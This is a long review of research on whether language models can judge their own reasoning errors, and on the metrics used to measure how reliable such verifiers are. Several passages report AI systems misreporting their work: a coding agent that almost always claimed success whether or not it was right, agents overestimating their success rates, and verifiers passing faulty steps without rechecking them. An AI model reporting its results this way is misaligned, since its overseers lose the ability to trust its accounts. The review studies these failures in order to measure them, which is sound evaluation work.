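# Can a language model trained on a teacher's verdicts judge its own reasoning errors?

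## What a self-generated verifier is and how its reliability is measured

Self-verification means having a language model judge solutions that it wrote itself. A language model generates text piece by piece, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing, and it writes a faulty proof as fluently as a sound one. The person who asked for the proof usually has no answer key. A check that told good proofs from bad would let that person discard bad answers, ask for another attempt, or at least know which answers to distrust. Developers have tried asking models for such a check. They have also trained models to give one by copying the judgements of a teacher, which may be a stronger model, an answer key, or the same model when shown the correct solution.

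It is unsettled whether copying a teacher's verdicts makes a model a good judge, partly because "good" can mean several things. For example, a model can copy its teacher closely and still accept most of its own mistakes.

### Solver, verifier and verdict

Take a small problem. A school buys 14 boxes of 12 pencils, hands out 95 pencils and then receives 20 more. How many does it have? Suppose a model writes:

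1. 14 × 12 = 168.
2. 168 − 95 = 83.
3. 83 + 20 = 103, so the school has 103 pencils.

Step 2 is wrong. The subtraction gives 73, and the school has 93 pencils. When the model writes these lines, it acts as the solver. A verifier reads the problem and the lines and returns a verdict, correct or incorrect. The verifier is self-generated if it is the same model as the solver, or a copy of the solver with some further training. The mistake in step 2 is then one of the model's own errors.

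An outcome verdict applies to the whole solution, which in practice mostly means the final answer, such as a verdict that 103 is incorrect. A step verdict also shows where the error is. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, have the verifier name the first wrong step, or return −1 if every step is right. Naming only the first wrong step avoids having to decide whether step 3, which does correct arithmetic on a wrong number, is also an error. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) formalizes the same idea by running the verifier on every opening stretch of the solution, starting with step 1 alone, then steps 1 and 2, and so on to the end.

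Outcome and step verdicts can differ. If the solver had made a second mistake in step 3 and written 83 + 20 = 93, the answer would be right but two of the three steps would be wrong. Zhou and colleagues note that language models sometimes reach a right answer this way. A verifier might also reject the pencil solution because of step 1, which is correct. Outcome scoring counts that rejection as a success, while step scoring counts it as a failure, so a tester has to define "wrong solution" and "caught error" beforehand.

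A verifier can write out a check without actually checking the step. In one case from Zhou and colleagues, a solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44 instead of x + 59. The verifier, the small open model Qwen3-8B, repeated the faulty working without recalculating it and passed the step. Another model had written the solution, so the verifier was not judging its own work.

### Where the check happens

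Current reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and this often includes passages that check an earlier result. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call such a passage a "recheck" and distinguish it from a "rethink", in which the model changes its approach. They collected solutions by four open models to problems from four mathematics benchmarks and used GPT-5 to classify the passages. About 85 to 95% of the rechecks confirmed the earlier result. This figure includes both correct results that the model rightly confirmed and wrong results that it failed to catch, so it is not a failure rate.

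Some checks happen in a later turn, after the solver has finished. For example, *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination* (2026) uses the same parameters (the numbers set by training) to produce both the answer and the check, and changes only the instructions. The checking instruction tells the model to keep its first answer unless it finds a clear inconsistency. This wording pushes verdicts towards acceptance even without any training in verification.

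The later turn may show the verifier the whole conversation or only the finished work. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) compared the two on 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. A review in a fresh session found 27.1% of the errors, a single review in the original session found 28.3%, and a second review in the original session found 22.7%. On a score that also penalises false findings, the fresh session clearly beat the second review. Song first reported that it also beat the single review, but withdrew that claim after excluding a run with unverifiable records and averaging over the others. A fresh context is therefore a reasonable precaution, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests.

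*VeriHarness* (2026), which studies long tasks for AI agents, gives several reasons why a model can do better when checking work than when producing it, even with the same parameters. Comparing several attempts exposes disagreements that no single attempt would reveal. The verifier can focus on one claim, and can look up a source or redo a calculation where the attempts did not. It can also use notes on past failures. Each of these gives the verifier something the solver lacked. There is much less reason to expect improvement from a later turn that adds nothing of this kind.

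The remaining form is a fine-tuned copy of the solver. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller and more specific set of examples, here solutions paired with verdicts or written critiques. The copy starts from the solver's parameters, so it inherits most of the solver's knowledge and gaps. Developers can also use one set of parameters for both solving and verifying. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a solver on a stronger model's checks and repairs of the solver's own attempts. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training phase in which the model grades its own attempts. This phase starts whenever the model's progress at solving stalls.

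### Why people expected checking to be the easier task

The LongCat report justifies that phase partly on the grounds that verification is easier than generation. Finding a root of x³ + 2x − 33 = 0 takes a method or some luck, but checking whether x = 3 is a root only requires calculating that 27 + 6 − 33 = 0. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, makes the same point about differential equations, where a proposed solution can be checked by substituting it into the equation, however it was found. Computer scientists call the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check NP, and most of them believe that some of these problems have no quick method of solution. Neural networks can also learn to verify solutions that they can't generate. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are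 routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, without being able to produce one.

But the advantage depends on the task and disappears when the check has to repeat the work. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei notes that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, and that fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. The pencil problem is somewhere in between. A verifier can redo the subtraction and risk the same slip, or it can add back (83 + 95 = 178) and see that the total is not 168.

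Questions of fact offer no such second way to check an answer. If a model gives the wrong year for a treaty, it needs the right year to catch the error, and it doesn't have it. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on trivia questions with four sizes of the open model Qwen-2. Filtering the answers by the model's own verdicts improved accuracy by less than one percentage point at every size. The paper also tested small sudoku puzzles, which are easy to check in principle, but filtering helped only the largest models, with around 70 billion parameters. The figures are out of date because they come from 2024 models, but it still holds that a task may permit an easy check that a given model can't carry out.

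A model that partly knows a fact may be able to verify it without being able to recall it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts and found that the models learned to recognise a fact before they could recall it, though with too little exposure they could do neither. Real facts gave a similar pattern. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time, but it accepted the true score in 80% of cases and rejected a false one in 88%. The experimenters supplied the false scores, though, and a model presumably finds its own wrong answers harder to reject because it already rated them as likely. When the model lacks the knowledge altogether, verification largely fails. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports verdicts close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very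 hard expert questions.

Accepting a solution also requires more checking than rejecting one. A single wrong step, such as 168 − 95 = 83, is enough to show that a solution is wrong, and anyone can confirm the error once it is pointed out. To accept a solution responsibly, a verifier must check every step and miss no errors.

Wei observes that an answer key makes almost any competition problem trivial to check. Many teachers have a reference solution during training, meaning a known correct answer or worked solution, but the verifier won't have one when it is used. The teacher compares 103 with 93, while the verifier has to find the bad subtraction. We therefore can't judge how hard the verifier's task is from how easy the teacher's is.

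### What a verdict can agree with

A tester can compare a verifier's verdicts with the truth, the teacher's labels, or the solver's confidence, and a verifier can score high on one of these comparisons but low on another.

The truth is whether the school has 103 pencils. The teacher's label is the verdict or critique that the student trains to reproduce, and it may be false. Theoretical work tends to assume that the labels are correct. *Verify to Amplify*, for example, studies how a learner comes to imitate a target verifier that is assumed to always agree with an infallible judge of correctness. In practice, a stronger model used as the teacher can be wrong. Even checking against an answer key can give a false label, because the key may contain mistakes or the solution may have reached the right number through bad steps.

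The solver's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, or how often it gives the same answer when it tries again. A verifier may mostly reproduce this confidence. It will then catch errors the solver was unsure about and miss those it was confident about, which are the errors a verifier is needed for. Good calibration, meaning that about 80% of answers given with 80% confidence are right, does not fix this. Suppose a solver gives 1,000 answers, each with 80% confidence, and 800 are right. The calibration is perfect, but a rule that accepts every answer above 50% confidence misses all 200 errors. *E-valuator* (2025) gives an example that concerns rejecting correct solutions. Rejecting only solutions that a calibrated score gives a 1% or lower chance of being correct does not limit the share of correct solutions rejected to 1%, because that share also depends on how many solutions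 were correct to begin with.

The question is whether a verifier that agrees with the teacher on training data can also detect the model's own natural errors on new problems. A natural error arises in ordinary solving, while an injected error is one that somebody deliberately wrote into a solution for a test, as Song did. Testers like injected errors because they know where each one is, but these errors may look quite unlike the mistakes a model makes unprompted, and a verifier that finds them may have learned to recognize signs of the injection. The problems need to be new because, on problems from its training set, the verifier may remember the label or rely on a surface feature that happens to be common in rejected solutions there.

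### Four outcomes and the rates that follow

With the truth in hand, every verdict falls into one of four cells. Luo and colleagues use these names:

| | Verifier rejects | Verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is wrong | Detected error | Missed error |
| Solution is correct | False alarm | Correct pass |

The measures of reliability are ratios of these cells, and they differ mainly in what they divide by.

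| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects |
| False acceptance rate, f | Share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts |
| Correct pass rate, c | Share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts |
| Pass reliability | Share of accepted solutions that are in fact correct |
| Verifier gain | Pass reliability minus the solver's accuracy |

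Machine-learning papers often call pass reliability "precision" and c the "true positive rate". In a paper that treats an error as the positive finding, the same terms describe how well the verifier detects errors, so comparing figures across papers requires checking their denominators first. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced verifier gain in a study of 37 models.

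The detection rate equals 1 − f only when every check returns a verdict, and some checks time out, crash or return unreadable output. If a verifier rejects 50 of 100 wrong solutions, accepts 30 and returns no verdict on 20, its detection rate is 50% and its false acceptance rate is 30%. Dropping the 20 from the count would raise the detection rate to 62.5%, even though the verifier caught no more errors. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests checking programs written by models, keeps such cases in the denominator and gives no credit for them.

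Pass reliability is what a user cares about, and it does not belong to the verifier alone. Let s be the solver's accuracy, and take N solutions. Of these, sN are correct and the verifier accepts a share c of them, which makes scN correct passes. The other (1 − s)N are wrong, and the verifier accepts a share f, which makes (1 − s)fN missed errors. The accepted pile holds both, and N cancels:

pass reliability = sc / (sc + (1 − s)f)

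For example, a verifier might have c = 0.9 and f = 0.4. These numbers are invented but close to the averages that Luo and colleagues measured in terminal agents, which are models that work by typing commands into a computer. If the solver is right 30% of the time, pass reliability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.28), or about 49%. If the solver is right 80% of the time, the same verifier's pass reliability is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08), or 90%. A developer who tests the verifier on easy problems could truthfully report that nine in ten accepted answers are correct, but a user with hard problems would find that about half of them are wrong.

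Subtracting s gives the verifier gain, about 19 percentage points for the weak solver and 10 for the strong one. So the setting with the more trustworthy accepted pile is also the one in which the verifier contributed less. A little algebra shows why:

verifier gain = s(1 − s)(c − f) / (sc + (1 − s)f)

The gain is positive only if c is larger than f, meaning the verifier accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones. A verifier that accepts everything (c = f = 1) adds nothing, and neither does one that flips a coin. The factor s(1 − s) shrinks as s approaches 0 or 1, because a solver that is nearly always wrong leaves few correct answers to keep and one that is nearly always right leaves few errors to remove. For the verifier in the illustration, the gain is largest at s = 0.4, where it reaches 20 points. When every check returns a verdict, the headline score in *VerifierBench* is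 c − f in percentage points. A verifier that always gives the same verdict scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100, regardless of how many solutions are correct.

For the weak solver, false acceptances reduce pass reliability more than false alarms do. Eliminating false alarms by raising c from 0.9 to 1 increases pass reliability from 49% to 52%, while lowering the false acceptance rate f from 0.4 to 0.3 increases it from 49% to 56%.

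The formula also gives the limit on what retrying can achieve. Iyengar (2026) derives the same expression in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* and calls it the "precision ceiling". If the solver makes several attempts at a problem and the system submits one of the accepted attempts at random, the chance of a correct submission is pass reliability multiplied by the chance that the verifier accepts at least one attempt. With s = 0.3 and the verifier from the illustration, this is 27% after one attempt and 48% after five, and it never exceeds 49%, however many attempts the solver makes. The chance that at least one of five attempts is correct is 83%, but the verifier can't reliably tell the correct attempts from the incorrect ones.

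These formulas can mislead because each rate is an average. Suppose a solver always succeeds on half of the problems and always fails on the rest. Then s = 0.5, and with c = 0.9 and f = 0.4, pass reliability over the whole batch is 69%. That figure applies if someone keeps the accepted solutions and leaves the other problems unanswered. If they instead retry each problem until the verifier accepts a solution, accuracy stays at 50%, because retrying never produces a correct answer to the problems the solver always fails. Real solvers tend toward this kind of split. Iyengar reports that the open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with an average success of 27% on a set of 128 mathematics problems, almost never solved 44 of them.

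The same false acceptance rate can also describe different behavior. A value of 0.4 may mean that every wrong solution has a 40% chance of being accepted, in which case requiring two independent passes would cut the rate to 16%. It may also mean that the verifier always accepts the same two-fifths of wrong solutions, in which case a second pass changes nothing. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) objects to average scores for model-based checkers because they can conceal such systematic failures. The evidence suggests that these failures are common. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. The values of c and f also change with the solver, although the illustration assumed they were fixed. Song and colleagues found that a fixed verifier gave smaller gains with more capable solvers,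 which they attributed to errors that are harder to detect.

### How high agreement can go with poor detection

Training directly improves a student's agreement with the teacher, but agreement is a weak guide to error detection. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 solutions are correct, 100 are wrong, and the teacher judges every one accurately. A student that agrees with the teacher on 95% of the solutions disagrees on 50. If all 50 disagreements fall on wrong solutions, the student's detection rate is 50%. If all 50 fall on correct solutions, it detects every error but raises 50 false alarms. A student that had learned only to say "correct" would reach 90% agreement without detecting any errors.

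The unfavourable case is more plausible. When nine in ten of the teacher's labels are "correct", a student that is unsure about a solution will agree with the teacher more often by accepting it, and the solutions it is unsure about are more likely than others to be wrong.

If the teacher is always right, A is the rate of agreement and s is the share of solutions that are correct, the detection rate can be as low as 1 − (1 − A)/(1 − s), or zero where that expression is negative. To be sure of detecting 90% of the errors, a developer needs 99% agreement when one solution in ten is wrong, but only 95% when half are wrong. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of solutions that are wrong.

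Agreement with the teacher is an even less reliable measure of error detection when the teacher makes mistakes. If the teacher in the example mistakenly accepts 20 of the 100 wrong solutions, a student that copies every label has 100% agreement but detects only 80% of the errors. A student that differs from the teacher only on those 20 solutions detects every error, even though its agreement is lower, at 98%.

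## How often untrained models miss their own errors

Training a verifier is worthwhile only if the trained model checks its work better than the same model does when asked to without training. Researchers have measured this baseline since 2023. At first they mostly studied whether answers improved after a check, and only later whether the verdicts were correct.

### The early claims and the tests that followed

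Several methods from 2023 had a model answer a question, criticise its answer and then revise it. Their developers reported large gains. The developers of one such method, Reflexion, called self-reflection "extremely useful to learn complex tasks over a handful of trials". *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) quotes this claim and tests it.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that Reflexion and a similar method called RCI had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. The model therefore could not change a right answer to a wrong one, and each request for another revision was a sign that the last answer was wrong. On a multiple-choice question, that sign rules out an option. With the key, revision raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, from 75.8%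 to 89.7%. Without the key, accuracy fell to 38.1% after one round. GPT-4 lost less on a sample of 200 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, where its accuracy rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the key and fell to 89.0% after two rounds without it.

The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62% to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems, but only to 58% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain. On CommonSenseQA, the second prompt lowered accuracy more than the first.

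Other early gains came from unequal comparisons. Having several copies of a model debate an answer improved accuracy on GSM8K, but a majority vote over the same number of responses did better (88.2% against 83.0% with nine responses). In a writing task, self-correction had helped because the feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues put the explanation in the original prompt, the first attempts scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

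Accuracy after revision depends on both noticing a mistake and fixing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested these abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first logical mistake, if any, in each. Five models then had to name the step with the first mistake or report that there was none. GPT-4 was the most accurate, at 52.87%. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly with each other on the same tasks. When Tyen and colleagues told models where the mistake was, the models' corrections raised accuracy on all five tasks.

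Asking about each step separately made the models find more mistakes, but it also made them flag more solutions that had none. The study is limited evidence about how well models find their own errors, because four of the five models were checking PaLM 2's work. PaLM 2 itself reached at most 25%, and Tyen and colleagues warn that this figure is probably biased by how they selected the solutions. Whose answer a model is checking can affect its judgment. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical-image questions, all six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) found that models struggled to locate mistakes in students' solutions even when given the correct solution.

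### When the verifier rejects too much

Missed errors are only part of the problem. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses tasks where a short program can check any solution exactly. In the Game of 24, the solver combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it finds a sequence of moves that rearranges stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the action names disguised.

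GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate query. If it rejected the solution, the system added the critique to the prompt and queried GPT-4 again, for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, the exact program judged the solutions instead and reported only whether each one was right or wrong.

| Task | First answer correct | After self-critique | With exact checker | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions rejected |
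|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every solution, so it detected 93.5% of the wrong ones but also rejected most of the correct ones. It accepted 5 of 118 correct colourings (c = 4.2%) and 25 of 382 wrong ones (f = 6.5%). Since c is smaller than f, the verifier gain is negative, and picking solutions at random would have been better than following the verdicts. The loop discarded good colourings and replaced them with worse ones until time ran out.

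The improvement came from having a reliable verdict, and the critiques themselves mattered little. When GPT-4 tried each graph 15 times without feedback and the exact program picked out any correct colouring, accuracy reached 40%, slightly better than with feedback.

### What has changed since

Blocksworld, the one task where self-critique helped GPT-4, is also where later models improved most. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025), self-critique raised Gemini 1.5 Pro from 49.8% to 89.3% on problems with three to five blocks, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 68% to 89.5%, without any outside verdict during the test. The prompt lists the conditions under which each action is allowed. The model goes through the plan one action at a time, checks those conditions and writes down the new state of the blocks. With a majority vote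 over five critiques, Gemini did almost as well as it did with an exact checker.

This result contradicts a general claim that models can't judge their own work. But planning puzzles come with complete rules, as Bohnet and colleagues point out, while a word problem doesn't state which steps are allowed. The model also has to be able to apply the rules, since the smaller Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld with the same method.

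*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 correction methods on a wider range of tasks. Its benchmark, CorrectBench, uses about 100 questions from each of seven datasets covering commonsense questions, mathematics and code. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine raised scores on the MATH dataset by 6.7 percentage points, while RCI lowered them by 0.2. On GSM8K, Reflexion without external tools lowered scores by 18.8 points. Self-Refine raised them by 5.3 points, slightly less than the 5.5 gained by asking for step-by-step reasoning without any correction.

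The largest gain, 22 points on the hard science questions of GPQA, is difficult to interpret because the starting accuracy was 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Something other than reasoning, perhaps answer formatting, probably lowered the starting accuracy, and a second attempt may have fixed that.

In CorrectBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of its right ones when it revised them by writing and answering its own checking questions. At these rates, revision raises accuracy only if the model starts out right less than about 84% of the time. Above that, it has so few errors to fix that it spoils more answers than it corrects. This may partly explain why the benchmark found little benefit for DeepSeek-V3, which started with high accuracy on most datasets. The correction rate doesn't measure how often a model detects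 its errors, because it leaves out cases where the model rejects a wrong answer but replaces it with another wrong one.

The benchmark's results for fine-tuned models are less useful for comparison with this baseline. The benchmark compares several different models with a single starting figure for each dataset, which mixes the effect of the correction training with differences between the models.

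Small models are still bad at judging their own answers. In Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, small open models solved each problem four times. If the answers disagreed, a checker examined one solution for each answer, quoting the facts the solution relied on and testing whether its method applied. When each solver checked its own solutions, scores were 3.3 points lower than with a majority vote on GSM8K, 2.3 lower on harder competition problems and 2.2 lower on engineering entrance questions. When a single stronger model checked the same solutions with the same instructions, scores were 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 points higher than with a majority vote. The solvers judged their own solutions sound about ten times as often as the stronger model did.

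The comparison changes both the checker's ability and whether it wrote the solutions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. It does show that a detailed checking procedure doesn't solve the problem by itself. The stronger model did even better when it could reason freely instead of filling in the required checks, gaining 9.2 points on the entrance questions.

### Checks that leave the answer unchanged

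Reasoning models now check their work without being asked, in the long reasoning they write before answering. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this checking in eight open models on five mathematics benchmarks. They used another model to find every point in the reasoning where the solver reached a possible final answer. Human reviewers judged 94% of a sample to be correctly identified. Kang and colleagues then compared each answer with the next one.

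More than 90% of the passages between successive answers left the answer unchanged or moved from one correct form to another. In most cases, less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The reasoning after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the text but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 90%, like the similar figures from Long and colleagues, includes right answers that the model had no reason to change. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model's first answer is right 70% of the time, for example, a gain of 3.5 points means that further checking fixed, on balance, about one in nine of the remaining errors. The results show that a model rarely abandons a wrong answer once it has written one down. Checking during reasoning may still be useful, because the gain doesn't count mistakes that the model caught before it reached any answer.

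Imitating such checks may not teach a model to catch errors either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on versions of correct solutions cut off after the first, second and up to the sixth appearance of an answer. Accuracy was 4.05 points higher after training on the versions with six answers than on those with one. Of this gain, 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. But because the solutions were all correct, most of their checks confirmed a right answer and gave the models little practice in rejecting a wrong one.

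### A diagnosis of ten terminal agents

Besides rereading their work, terminal agents can check it by running a program, inspecting a file or querying a server. Luo and colleagues measured whether these checks catch errors by having each of ten agents attempt the 89 tasks of TerminalBench2.1 three times. All the agents ran in the same simple software framework, with no instruction to verify anything.

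An agent often repairs its work before submitting it, so the final result doesn't show what the agent was checking. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for the agent's first complete solution, which it reached once it had attempted the whole task and could have submitted the result. Three language models read each record and identified the command that completed this solution. They also classified each check between that command and the first repair by whether its output exposed an error, showed none or was unusable.

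Luo and colleagues then replayed the agent's commands up to that point in a fresh copy of the task environment. They scored the result with the benchmark's official evaluator and used that score as the truth against which to compare the agent's own check. In one task, an agent had to complete a formal proof that addition gives the same result in either order. It wrote a full proof and ran the checker, which reported an error. The agent corrected the faulty step, ran the checker again and finished. The replay confirmed that the first proof was wrong, so this counts as a detected error and a successful repair.

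Agents checked their first complete solution in 99.53% of cases. About 68% of first solutions were wrong, so an error signal given at random would have been right about that often. When a check signalled an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. But the checks detected only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own check, 51.52% were correct (the pass reliability). Agents repaired 49.36% of the errors they detected.

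| Agent | First solution correct | Detection rate | Pass reliability | Detected errors repaired | Final solution correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 29.8% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 42.2% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 19.9% | 71.5% | 43.9% | 25.4% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 24.8% | 62.8% | 44.7% | 36.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0% | 63.4% | 54.1% | 55.0% | 56.9% |
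| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25.3% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 30.6% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 67.3% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6% | 48.9% | 55.8% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 62.8% | 75.7% | 78.7% |

The four best solvers had the lowest detection rates, probably because they made fewer obvious mistakes and a larger share of their errors were ones a quick test doesn't reveal. They still had higher pass reliability than the other agents because more of their first solutions were correct. The verifier gain was roughly 15 to 25 points for every agent, so the checks were informative even though a pass was weak evidence of success.

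In the same data, however, accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 points between the agents' first complete solution and their final one, with gains from 14.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 36.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Many of the "errors" were drafts that an agent wrote to test, as a programmer does. A wrong first draft is not a serious failure if the agent finds the problem before it submits.

Multiplying each agent's rates suggests that errors the agents detected and then repaired account for only about 18 or 19 of the 25 points. Some agents presumably improved solutions after a check that had shown no error. The judges may also have sometimes placed the first complete solution too early. The replay would then score unfinished work as wrong, and a later check that rightly passed the finished work would count as a missed error.

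The reliability of the detection rate therefore depends on the three judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 was also one of the ten agents. On 20 records with human-reviewed labels, each judge got all the main labels right in 77 to 87% of cases. A majority vote settled most disagreements, but all three judges agreed on the exact position of the first solution in only 74% of records. The replays were more dependable, with 98% producing a valid score.

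The judges' instructions also make 61.43% a generous figure for the agents' own judgement. Judges had to count a check as exposing an error if its output contradicted the task, even when the agent initially overlooked the contradiction. But they also had to count a successful narrow test, such as confirming that a file existed, as a pass, whether or not the agent took it as proof that the whole task was done. The figures describe the evidence the agents' checks produced better than what the agents concluded from it.

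Luo and colleagues concentrate on repair because agents that repaired more of their detected errors also had higher final accuracy (a correlation of 0.98). This is unsurprising, since successful repairs raise final accuracy and a more capable agent does better on both measures. The researchers then train weaker agents on a stronger model's checks and repairs, but their diagnosis is based on agents without that training.

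An agent's checks of its own work are less informative when the environment gives little feedback. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), a coding agent carried out tasks in business software that rejected malformed requests but not poor decisions or breaches of company policy. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate the chance that a coding task would succeed. All three models overestimated their success rates, both before the work and when reviewing the finished code. The true rates were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 27% for Opus 4.5 and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro.

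### Research-level proofs

Proofs of new results usually can't be checked against an answer key or by running a program. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes problems with using coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to prove such results. A model that checked a proof in the session where it had written it tended to accept its own argument. The same model still often missed subtle flaws when it checked the proof in a separate call, without the earlier conversation. A verifier also overlooked important problems when it had to check the problem statement, citations, structure and individual steps at once. These are qualitative observations from building the system, reported without counts, so they can't establish how common the failures were.

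The finished system, QED, first checks that the proof addresses the exact problem, that its citations are real and that its parts fit together. It then examines the individual steps. When GPT-5.5 both wrote and checked the proofs, in separate calls, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 attempts, and mathematicians in the relevant fields confirmed all 17. So a model can judge its own proofs strictly, at least with this much structure around it. But 17 is a small sample. Even if the proofs were independent, and attempts at related problems may not be, the result would be consistent with as few as about 84% of accepted proofs being correct. We also can't tell from this result how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct.

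## Finding out why a model misses its own errors

Suppose the model that wrote 168 − 95 = 83 then judges its own solution correct. It may be able to subtract, and would have caught the error in a pupil's homework, but did not recheck a line it had already written. Or it may lack the knowledge to spot the error, like a model that has learned the wrong year for a treaty. A developer can address the failure to recheck by moving the solution into a fresh conversation or by training the model to check more often, but neither step gives the model knowledge it lacks.

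A single missed error doesn't show whether the model failed to look for it or lacked the knowledge to recognize it, so researchers need controlled comparisons. They test for a failure to look by keeping the error fixed and changing only whose text it appears in. They test for missing knowledge by removing every sign of who wrote the answer and starting a fresh conversation. If the model still accepts the error, and makes it again when solving the problem from scratch, authorship was not the main obstacle.

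### The same error in the user's text and in the model's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed a wrong answer, such as 3 as the sum of 1 and 1, either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, as though the model had just written it. The model then carried on from there. The question and the error were the same in both versions. Tsui ran this test on 14 open models without reasoning training and counted how often each one still reached the correct final answer. The "blind spot" compares the two rates:

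blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A value of 0 means that the model corrects both equally often, and a value of 1 means that it never corrects the error in its own text. The average was 0.645. Tsui used trivial questions, grade-school word problems with mistakes written by GPT-4.1, and harder mathematics problems with mistakes from real model solutions. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 models, including when Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's text.

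| Problems | Error in user's text | Error in model's text | Error in model's text, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| Grade-school word problems | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Adding one word, without any training or hint about where the mistake was, reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

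But nobody had asked the models to check anything. A model could end its reply without addressing an error in its own text, as it does in Tsui's illustration, but it had to respond somehow to an error in the user's message. The blind spot therefore measures how rarely a model corrects its own error without being asked, which may differ from how often it would accept the same error when asked for a verdict. Every item also contains an error, so the results can't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

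*The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) comes closer to testing verification because its models did have to audit a claim. Presenting the claim as someone else's work helped them flag the error more than telling them to distrust themselves or repeating the claim within their own text. The experiment had only 30 cases per setting, and a plain request for an audit had failed in all of them, so it shows that the effect exists but not how common it is. Someone also had to find the faulty claim first, which is most of a verifier's job.

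Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In the usual collections of example answers for training chat models, the median answer contains no words like "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median answers contain 30 and 170 such words. To test this explanation, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning samples from one of these two collections. The model's correction of errors in its own text rose from 1.9% to 36.3% on the word problems and from 2.0% to 23.2% on the harder mathematics. Since more than 98% of the samples were not about mathematics, they seem to have taught the model a habit of going back over its work rather than much arithmetic.

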